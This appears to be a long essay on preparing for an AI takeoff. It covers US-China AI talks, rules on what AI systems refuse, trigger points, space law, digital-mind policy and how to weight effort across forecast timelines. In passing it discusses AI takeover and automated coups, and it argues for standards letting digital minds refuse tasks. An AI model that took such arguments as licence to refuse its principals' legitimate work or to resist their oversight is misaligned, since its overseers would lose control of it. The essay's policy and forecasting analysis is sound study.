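The US and China were talking by late 2026, but about narrower subjects. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

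After the summit, Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump said both leaders also wanted at least minimal safeguards on AI. Asked what these would be, he said they had not gone into definitions (*Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, from the Romanian outlet Realitatea).

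None of these terms deals with what a winner would owe a loser. The US Commerce Department had also tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips days before the leaders met. The dialogue is still useful, because governments that already exchange testing methods have a place to raise harder subjects. But treaties usually take at least two years, and an enforceable treaty on sharing power would probably take longer, because the negotiators would also have to invent ways to check compliance.

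People outside government can shorten the work of drafting a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) covers its fifteen articles and a possible path to adoption. This agreement would pause dangerous AI development rather than divide its rewards, but lawyers could draft a power-sharing treaty in the same way, though governments would still have to negotiate it themselves.

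### Rules for AI systems and the people who command them

A company can decide what its AI systems refuse to do much faster than two governments can agree on a treaty. The company has to write the rule, train the next model to follow it and test the result, which takes months. It loses the chance once the people the rule would restrain have come to depend on AI that obeys them.

In a list for Forethought, Finnveden proposes that researchers collect cases in which the usual sources of authority disagree, such as a president and a court, and specify how powerful AI can become before a developer must have settled them all. The developer would train its systems on the answers and prevent any small group of employees from secretly retraining them. Opposition parties and allied governments could receive the right to audit AI that the army or police use. Outsiders can start without permission by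 testing today's models on the same cases and publishing the models' answers.

Settled rules would also help diplomats. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if countries could verify how a rival's AI would behave in nearly every situation, they could better judge how threatening it was, and treaties would be easier to reach.

The understanding between Trump and Xi keeps a person in command of major military action, which guards against machines starting wars on their own. It does not protect against that person ordering troops to arrest the legislature. That protection has to come from systems or soldiers that refuse the order. In the United States, whether AI systems refuse still depends on each company, because Congress has passed no federal law on the subject.

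#### Who is in charge when takeoff starts

People who hold power when takeoff starts will be hard to replace during it. Political terms last for years, chief executives usually stay for about as long, and finding a successor can take many months. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that Trump has two years left in office, so a takeoff before 2029 would almost certainly begin under him. No remaining presidential election could change this, and voters have already chosen the Congress that takes office in January 2027.

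Company posts are easier to influence in that time. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that machine learning researchers form a "union of concerned computer scientists" and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. They would have to organise soon, since they will lose most of their bargaining power once AI can do their work. The open letter that 1,171 employees signed in 2026 shows that many of them will act together, although signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. Investors can also withhold money, and journalists can expose misconduct.

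Other measures work no matter who is in charge. Companies could screen candidates for the most sensitive jobs, protect employees who report suspicious behaviour and require several people to approve access to a powerful model. None of this needs a new law, and a willing company could do most of it within a year.

#### Officials who can use AI

An agency can get permission to use the best models within months, but training staff takes longer, and new funding has to wait for the budget cycle. These slower steps therefore have to begin before takeoff. Most federal uses of AI whose stage of development is known have not moved past the pilot stage.

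Decision-makers also need background knowledge of their own. Even with excellent advice, a minister who first hears of digital minds or automated coups during takeoff will have to learn about the subject while making decisions about it. MacAskill and Moorhouse count this learning among the lead times that superintelligence may not shorten much. It is also one of the easiest to deal with early.

### Agreeing on a trigger

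MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a trigger that would take effect once AI had automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. Politicians could accept such a trigger more easily than an immediate restriction, because they would give up almost nothing if AI never reached that point.

A trigger is useful only if it leads to action, such as convening Finnveden's constitutional convention. Finnveden also suggests a norm against a "first strike" intelligence explosion, under which no country or company could start one unless a rival already had or most other nations agreed. Rules for space could also take effect when takeoff begins, or when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's.

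There may be little time left to agree on the details. At the pace Anthropic reported for the five months to August 2026, the share of its research and development that AI completes would pass 50 per cent in about January 2027. Five months is too short for a reliable forecast, and the company's measure may not match what MacAskill and Moorhouse mean by half the labour. One company could also reach the halfway point long before the others.

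Those uncertainties are a reason to settle the definition now. A company near the threshold will know which definition lets it continue, and will argue for that one. Negotiators have to decide what counts as labour, who measures it and whether one company is enough to set off the trigger. They could do this in months if they were willing, and a government could adopt a provisional version before its rivals agreed to the same one.

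### Space and digital minds

Space law changes slowly, but MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted major new agreements around 2027, based mostly on correspondence with senior international civil servants. If they are right, campaigners have about a year to influence the drafts. A delay would give campaigners more time, but it would also give more time to anyone hoping to claim resources before the rules are agreed.

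MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a treaty could require UN approval before anyone claims or uses resources in space, perhaps only until a certain date. Advocates could pursue this without persuading negotiators to divide up the solar system. A clause restricting missions to other stars might pass without much opposition, because few people in space law are thinking about such missions. The field also has few experts, so a campaign has few people to convince.

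Space could also become part of a bargain between the United States and China. The notes to a podcast by Forethought list several advantages of starting first in space, including scarce orbital slots and material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth. As with superintelligence, it would be worth agreeing in advance to share these advantages, because neither country yet knows which one will have them.

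Work on digital minds combines very short and very long lead times. A company could decide within months to let its systems say whether they object to a task, and to investigate the objections. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose minimum standards of this kind for any mind that might be sentient, such as the ability to refuse tasks for good reasons and to ask to leave its situation. Some protections have no human equivalent. For example, a company might have to promise not to restart a digital person from a saved copy after that person has chosen to leave permanently.

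Settling the law on digital people would take far longer. In 2025 almost nobody had tried to work out what legal protection they should have, and by late 2026 campaigners were still fighting over whether anyone should be able to claim rights for AI at all. The chance to influence the first rules will disappear as companies build businesses on whatever is legal now.

### What fits into two years

The lead times in this table are rough estimates based on the examples above, and they assume that the people involved are willing to act.

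| Action | Lead time | What two years allow | What ten years would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing power between countries | 1 year for a national promise, 3 to 10 for an enforceable treaty | Promises, a draft treaty and regular talks | Tested methods of verification |
| Rules on what AI refuses | 3 to 12 months | Rules in several generations of models | Laws, court decisions and independent audits |
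| Changing who holds office | Months in companies, up to 4 years for a president | New safeguards and some new company leaders | Two presidential elections and a generation of trained officials |
| Government use of AI | Months for permission, about 2 years for budgets | Access and training for the most important offices | Routine use, with experience of where AI fails |
| Trigger points | 3 to 12 months | A definition and a planned response in at least one country | An international agreement |
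| Space law | 2 to 5 years | A clause in a treaty already under discussion | A separate agreement on resources |
| Digital minds | Months for company rules, 10 years for settled law | Provisional standards | An academic field and tested legislation |

Every action has a version that can be done in two years, usually a promise, a draft or a rule that one organisation can adopt alone. The ten-year versions mostly need several parties to trust one another. If takeoff comes in 2028, those longer projects will have achieved little unless they have produced something useful by then. Someone planning a treaty or a new academic field can allow for this by publishing a usable draft in the first year.

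### The objection that the problems are too hard

In November 2025 Dickens argued that most people who work on these challenges use the wrong method. They write a research agenda, study some of its questions and pay others to study the rest. In his view this won't solve the problems if transformative AI arrives within a decade, because researchers can't tell how much progress they are making or how much work remains. He later said he had seen approximately zero research reports on these problems that asked how anyone would solve them if timelines were short.

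The number of problems makes this worse, because failing at any one of them could be catastrophic. Dickens lists eight and says the list is incomplete. If researchers had an even chance of solving each one, independently of the others, their chance of solving all eight would be 1 in 256. With a 90 per cent chance for each, it would be 43 per cent.

Dickens considers four alternatives to direct research.

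1. Research into which approach would help with all the problems at once. He describes his own essay as an example, and thinks the returns diminish quickly because at some point people have to choose a strategy.
2. A pause in the development of the most advanced AI, which he prefers despite doubting that it is achievable.
3. Human-level AI first, as an assistant with these problems, perhaps followed by a pause. The assistant would have to be aligned well enough and impossible to trick into unethical work. Without a pause, people would have to solve everything in the gap before AI took control of the future.
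4. Work on steering superintelligence towards solving the problems itself. He knew of nobody doing this full-time, and AI companies would still have to adopt the results.

#### Solving a problem and avoiding a permanent mistake

The objection is strong against trying to finish moral philosophy by 2030, but much weaker against the actions in the table, because most of them don't require solving the philosophical questions first. Negotiators can ban missions to other stars for 30 years without knowing who should own a galaxy. A company can stop training its models to deny being sentient while scientists still disagree about what sentience is. Disagreement about how to use power can itself give two countries a reason to agree to share it.

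These measures prevent an irreversible decision and leave the question open for people who will know more. Whether they succeed depends on practical matters, such as whether a government signs an agreement or a company keeps its word, so philosophy's slow progress over three centuries is little evidence of how well they will work.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect success at some of the eight challenges to make success at others more likely. If AI improved public reasoning, for example, leaders would be less likely to mishandle other challenges because they were ignorant or manipulated. Avoiding permanent mistakes also lets people correct the ordinary ones, so they don't have to get every problem right the first time.

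Even so, much of Dickens's complaint stands. Much of the most urgent work is negotiation, drafting and persuasion rather than research, and his complaint holds against any research agenda whose proponents can't say which decision it will inform, or when. The pause he prefers also has to be judged by its lead time, like everything else here, since a pause that depends on a treaty would take years to arrange.

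#### What his readers said

One reader of Dickens thought that most of the eight problems seemed solvable, apart from moral error and the philosophical side of AI welfare. The reader saw getting AI to respect animals as mainly a matter of governance, and gradual loss of human influence as a hard problem that needs campaigns. The reader is probably right that the list mixes problems of knowledge with problems of power. But problems of power can be just as hard, as decades of negotiation over nuclear weapons have shown.

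Another pointed out that at least half a dozen companies and a dozen governments could each afford to hire 10,000 philosophers, humanities scholars and social scientists to work on these questions, but that none had. The possibility of hiring on that scale weakens the comparison with the past 300 years, when far fewer people worked on such questions and none of them had a deadline. It doesn't show that 10,000 philosophers would reach an answer in time or agree on one.

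A third reader suggested that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own company, may be working on AI that acts ethically rather than AI that simply does what people want. Sutskever has said he wants AI to care about all sentient beings. Dickens was glad to hear this but doubted that the remark described the company's actual work.

In a separate discussion of the essay, one critic agreed that the field had too many researchers and too few people doing other things, but suspected that many of those other things would not help much either. This seems the fairest warning for someone persuaded by the table, since leaving research to draft a treaty that no diplomat will read would gain nothing.

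### Rules made too early

Early rules can be wrong, and they are often made early because they will last. If the next space treaty lasts as long as the present one and gives the wrong people the right to claim asteroids, it could do more harm than no agreement.

People may also give up things whose value they don't yet understand. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for an equal share of national wealth. Inflation was ruining most citizens and few knew anything about share markets, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A small number of insiders ended up with most of the wealth. People given shares in the resources of space could make the same mistake, and if AI had taken their jobs, they would have no wages to buy the shares back.

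Policy on digital minds could go wrong in several ways. If each running copy of an AI had one vote, whichever system copied itself fastest would gain most of the political power. Giving AIs broad legal rights could make an AI takeover easier, while a law that permanently ruled out rights could permit cruelty on an enormous scale. Nobody yet knows which of these errors is most likely.

Forethought's safeguards mostly limit how much people can commit. For instance, a law could forbid anyone to sign away more than 10 per cent of their future claims, or a later panel could cancel deals that were clearly unwise when made. Expiry dates similarly limit how long treaties bind.

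Such safeguards can have a large benefit. Suppose a new rule has a 60 per cent chance of improving the future by 2 points and a 40 per cent chance of making it worse by 2 points. Its expected value is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. If later generations could undo half the damage from a bad rule without weakening a good one, the expected value would double to 0.8.

How easy a rule should be to undo depends on who would be undoing it. The people who review rules on digital minds or asteroid mining will probably know more than the people who wrote them, so an expiry date makes sense. But when a limit on power comes up for review, the person in charge may be the one who gains most from removing it. Rules against seizing control of a government should therefore be much harder to change, even though the people who write them will make some mistakes. It helps that people understand these rules best, after centuries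 of experience with coups and constitutions.

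## How to divide effort when date and speed are unknown

Most preparations for takeoff have a short version, such as one company's rule for its AI systems, and a long version, such as a treaty. A foundation with ten staff can't pursue both versions of every project, and nobody knows when takeoff will start or how long it will last. To divide its effort, the foundation needs to estimate how likely each scenario is and how much its work would achieve in that scenario, and it needs a way to combine the two estimates.

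### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters who name different years are often forecasting different events. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses three milestones:

- Automated Coder: a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
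- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, so it can automate all white-collar work.

The second is closest to full automation of AI research, though it could come slightly earlier, because a team of AIs that could outperform people at research might still benefit from human help.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave median forecasts for the first milestone of November 2027 (Daniel Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Eli Lifland). Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected the second, harder milestone in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that the third would arrive before 2028. Both sets of forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

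The biggest reason for the change was a METR study of AI research at Anthropic. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The growth of computing power for training had not sped up, and METR thought AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration, at a rough guess four fifths. On that guess, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times its historical level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Even in the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 per cent.

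A surprise of that size justifies a large revision, but outsiders can't check much of the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The forecasters then extrapolated in several ways and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods start from the same company's data, so their rough agreement adds little evidence. In August the forecasters had been somewhat encouraged that three methods gave similar dates, but they abandoned those dates within three months.

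Zvi Mowshowitz changed his forecast less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the default. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent, according to the Russian outlet Inc.

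OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance deep learning and alignment. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6 per cent before the METR study came out. A company's target shows what it is trying to do and perhaps what it wants investors to believe, so it deserves less weight than a forecast with stated odds.

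Slower forecasts are easy to find too. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a combination of questions on Metaculus and Manifold, two public forecasting sites, and a survey of AI academics. The table lists these with the newer forecasts and two that Toby Ord gives or cites.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
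| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI, without a deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Legg | Late 2026 | AGI | 65% by 2028 |
| Metaculus and Manifold combined | December 2025 | AGI | 50% by 2030 |
| Ord | July 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific progress | Median 2038 |
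| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | Cited in March 2026 | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
| AI academics | 2023 | AGI, under two definitions | Median 2047 or 2116 |

The slower forecasts all predate the METR study, and some of the forecasters would probably give earlier dates now. But part of the gap exists because the forecasts are about different milestones. Ord told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that a newly trained superintelligent system might be like a brilliant graduate who has no experience of how a newspaper or a large company works. He guessed that it might need between six months and 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. On that view, AI research could be fully automated years before AI met his definition.

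### Planning over the whole range of dates

Kokotajlo is well known for expecting advanced AI soon, but his forecasts have covered a wide range of dates. In March 2026 Ord examined his distribution for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27 per cent chance that such AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He gave a 28 per cent chance that it would arrive in the current US presidential term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that and 24 per cent later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have ignored nearly two thirds of his probability.

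Ord concludes in *Broad Timelines* that people should plan with a wide distribution of dates rather than choose between short and long timelines. One reason is that well-informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow range has to assume most of them are wrong. Another is that many of those people, like Kokotajlo, are unsure themselves. Ord's own 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

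A forecast that covers a wide range of dates can still shift a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By August it was November 2027. Disagreement among experts is a good reason to be unsure, but not to give old forecasts as much weight as those that account for new evidence.

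Ord warns against two ways of misusing uncertainty. A minister might hear that experts can't agree and pick the most convenient date. Ord compares this to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Others might wait for the uncertainty to clear up, but it probably won't until takeoff is under way, and by then only the crudest responses will be possible.

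Toby Ord recommends giving scenarios in which advanced AI arrives early somewhat more effort than their probability alone would justify, since society will be least prepared for them. He thinks governments and universities put too little effort into these scenarios, while people who already work on AI risk may put in too much. Slow projects can become far more valuable than quick ones. For example, Ord and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined and pledged part of their income to charity.

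In the interview, Ord suggested that individuals specialise while the community covers the range of possible timelines. For example, building a European alternative to American AI companies would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but might be the most important project if it were ten years away. A few people can reasonably bet on ten years, as long as everyone else doesn't make the same bet.

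#### Whether early work carries over

In his reply to Ord's essay, Ryan Greenblatt agrees with planning for a wide range of timelines. He argues for concentrating on short ones partly because of leverage, and partly because he expects work aimed at early scenarios to remain useful if AI comes late, whereas work aimed at late scenarios tends to be less useful if AI comes early. For example, a company can adopt a rule this year that stops an AI system from helping with a coup, and still need that rule in 2040. A new academic field would contribute little if AI came in 2028, because the field would still be half-built.

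The pattern doesn't always hold. One reader pointed out that Anthropic and other companies have justified building advanced AI themselves by saying it might come soon, and that this does harm by speeding everyone up. Ord worries that people who plan only for the next two years will compromise their principles to please whoever is in power now. If they loudly predict advanced AI in 2027 and it doesn't arrive, they may also lose the credibility they would need in 2035.

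Greenblatt's advice is least certain for non-alignment challenges. He allows one possible exception to it, for work that makes the future better in ways other than preventing takeover, and most work on these challenges is of that kind.

Michael Dickens disputed a different claim in Ord's essay, that people who work on AI risk already hedge strongly against early AI. He thinks too many of them do alignment research and too few try to lengthen timelines, even though alignment research is less likely to succeed if AI comes soon. He also complains that research on non-alignment challenges ignores short timelines, which amounts to poor hedging. He allows that some research agendas may still be worth pursuing if they are valuable enough in scenarios where AI comes late. His criticism rests on his impression of the field rather than a count of projects, but a funder could test it by asking each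 grantee what they would have ready by the end of 2028.

### Weighting each period by leverage

Forethought estimated leverage at different dates but left their likelihood aside. Trevor Levin's *Timelines to what?*, on Coefficient Giving's Substack, Multiplier, combines the two:

*weight of a period = chance of the period × leverage in it ÷ sum of the same products for all periods*

Levin starts from when people will make the decisions that matter most, rather than from the date AI arrives, because some of those decisions come well before or after any technical milestone. Greenblatt told him that about 15 per cent of the importance lies before 2029, 25 per cent in 2029–2032, 20 per cent in 2033–2036 and 40 per cent later. Multiplying these by Levin's leverage figures of 3, 1, 1 and ⅓ gives 45, 25, 20 and about 13, which rescale to weights of 44, 24, 19 and 13 per cent.

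He applies the method to someone considering a two-year master's degree in public policy from January 2027. The degree would make each later year of work 40 per cent more effective until the end of 2036. If AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, the two options would be equal, because five years of improved work are worth seven years of ordinary work (5 × 1.4 = 7). With Greenblatt's figures for importance, the degree is slightly better, scoring 63 ((25 + 20) × 1.4) against 60 without it (15 + 25 + 20). With the leverage weights, it is worse, scoring about 60 against 87, because the student would spend the most valuable years in class.

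Levin is tentative about the multipliers and isn't telling everyone to skip graduate school. He also doubts that the AI safety field's division of effort is far from the one his weights suggest.

The multipliers also differ between kinds of work. Suppose someone gives takeoff a 20 per cent chance of starting before 2029, 40 per cent in 2029–2036 and 40 per cent later. The first row below uses Levin's multipliers. The second uses 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which someone might choose if they agreed with Forethought that trajectory impact is greater at later dates.

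| Multipliers | Before 2029 | 2029–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 and ⅓ | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.5, 1 and 1.5 | 9% | 36% | 55% |
| 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 | 24% | 48% | 29% |

People can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree completely about which period deserves the most effort.

The third row accounts for the possibility of waiting, so it is the relevant one for someone deciding what to do this year. Suppose that if nobody starts the work now, it loses all its value in the earliest scenario, half in the middle one and a fifth in the latest. Multiplying the second row's leverage by those fractions gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, and the latest scenario's weight falls from 55 to 29 per cent. All these multipliers are invented, but accounting for waiting will usually shift weight towards earlier scenarios.

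### Adding takeoff speed

The same method works with speed as a second dimension. The table divides each period into fast and slow takeoffs, with fast ones making up three quarters of takeoffs before 2029, half in the middle period and a quarter in the later one. These shares are assumptions based on the argument that early takeoffs are more likely to be software-driven.

Leverage also depends on takeoff speed. Suppose that early work on preventing coups is three times as useful in a fast takeoff, because opponents would have little time to organise, but that the chance of avoiding AI takeover is a third lower. The work is then worth twice as much in a fast takeoff as in a slow one (3 × ⅔). The leverage column uses the third row above for slow takeoffs and doubles it for fast ones.

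| Scenario | Chance | Leverage | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029, fast | 15% | 1.0 | 24% |
| Before 2029, slow | 5% | 0.5 | 4% |
| 2029–2036, fast | 20% | 1.0 | 32% |
| 2029–2036, slow | 20% | 0.5 | 16% |
| After 2036, fast | 10% | 0.6 | 10% |
| After 2036, slow | 30% | 0.3 | 14% |

Fast takeoffs have a 45 per cent chance in this example but receive about two thirds of the weight. The most likely scenario, a slow takeoff after 2036, receives 14 per cent of the weight.

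Multiplying a figure for date by a figure for speed can count the effect of speed twice. Early scenarios get a low date multiplier partly because takeover seems more likely in them, and it seems more likely partly because early takeoffs may be fast. Someone who had already allowed for this in the date multiplier would have to leave it out of the speed multiplier. Estimating each of the six scenarios directly is safer, although few people have much basis for judging even one.

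### From weights to a budget

The share of its money that a funder should spend on a period depends on how quickly the returns to extra work diminish as well as on the period's weight, so a weight of 53 per cent needn't mean 53 per cent of the money. The table shows the best division for weights of 53, 35 and 12 per cent, assuming that work on each period helps only in that period and that nobody else is working on any of them.

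| How value grows with effort | Before 2029 | 2029–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the logarithm | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| With the square root | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| In proportion | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A budget does the most good when the last hour spent on each period adds the same value. With logarithmic returns, that hour adds the period's weight divided by the hours spent there, so the hours should be proportional to the weights. With square-root returns, the hours should be proportional to the squares of the weights. If returns don't diminish, every hour should go to the period with the highest weight.

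Where one person should work depends on what others are already doing. If a field of 100 people should have 53 of them on the earliest period and 80 are already there, the next recruit should work on a later period. This is why Ord prefers to judge the community's portfolio as a whole. For the same reason, Levin's multipliers can't stay fixed. The early multiplier is high partly because of neglect, so it should fall as more people follow his advice.

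Greenblatt says that some work helps in several scenarios. One project might be aimed at a takeoff before 2029 but keep some of its value if takeoff came later. Another might be useless before 2029 but as valuable in later scenarios as the first project is in early ones. With chances of 20, 40 and 40 per cent and no multipliers, the first project is better only if it keeps at least three quarters of its value in later scenarios. With Levin's multipliers, it is better even if it keeps none. With multipliers of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, it has to keep 90 per cent. Greenblatt's point is therefore most useful when the choice is otherwise close. Someone who thinks trajectory work has far more leverage in late scenarios can accept it without changing plans.

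People may also have to work on a project long before the period it is meant for. A foundation can keep most of the money it sets aside for late scenarios until the 2030s and spend it after learning more. But a treaty or a new academic field that takes ten years has to begin soon, even if late scenarios get only 12 per cent of the weight. Money for scenarios before 2029 is useless unless the foundation spends it in the next two years. A sensible budget for 2027 could therefore consist mostly of quick projects, plus a few very slow ones that would be too late if they started in 2032.

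### Signs that should move effort

New evidence should shift effort between scenarios in proportion to how much more likely the evidence is in one than in another. Suppose a sign is three times as likely to appear if takeoff starts before 2029 as if it starts later. Someone who gave an early takeoff a 20 per cent chance should raise that to 43 per cent after seeing the sign (0.2 × 3 ÷ (0.2 × 3 + 0.8)). With Levin's multipliers, the weight of the earliest period would rise from 53 to 77 per cent. With multipliers of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, it would rise from 9 to 23 per cent, and the latest period would still have the highest weight, at 46 per cent.

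The most direct sign is how much AI speeds up AI research. If another study like METR's found that the speed-up had grown from 1.7 to 3, an early and fast takeoff would be much more likely. If the figure stayed near 1.7 for a year, a growth spurt followed by a stall would fit better, and effort should move towards slower scenarios. If chips or experiments began to hold up research, that would also suggest a slower takeoff. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

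Self-reported productivity is a weaker sign. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what employees had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. They said this in informal polls and interviews, and people find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without AI.

But evidence from everyday work suggests slower progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. The length of tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Anthropic has not published comparable data.

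These findings can both be true. METR found that people were still in charge of research at Anthropic and that most of the speed-up came from using AI as an assistant, which doesn't require AI to work alone for weeks. If the speed-up kept growing while unsupervised tasks stayed short, AI research would get faster without reaching full automation. A rapid increase in the length of real tasks that AI can complete unsupervised would therefore be more alarming now than another high benchmark score.

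Companies' own warning thresholds are useful because the companies chose them before seeing the results. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November the co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on how Anthropic measures up to its own safety policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A company's admission that it has crossed a threshold should count for more than a denial, since it has commercial reasons to say that it hasn't.

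A binding slowdown would be a reason to move effort towards later scenarios, especially because the AI Futures forecasts assume that there won't be one. A voluntary promise would be a much weaker reason. The odds also change as time passes without a takeoff. If there hasn't been one by the end of 2028, the chances of 20, 40 and 40 per cent for the three periods become 50 per cent for each of the later two, and anyone who has used all their resources on the first period will have none left for the others.

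Revising too often also wastes effort. Someone who started new projects after each of Kokotajlo's updates would have done so three times in 2026 and probably finished very little. Mowshowitz argues that people who changed their minds dramatically after the METR study had mostly failed to update earlier, when the companies were already reporting similar speed-ups. Regular reviews with thresholds chosen in advance would help with both problems. After a review, unspent money and staff with general skills can move to other projects within weeks, while a treaty negotiation abandoned halfway may leave nothing behind. Changes in the forecasts should therefore mostly affect which slow projects begin. A slow project already under way should be stopped only if it has become very unlikely to finish in time.
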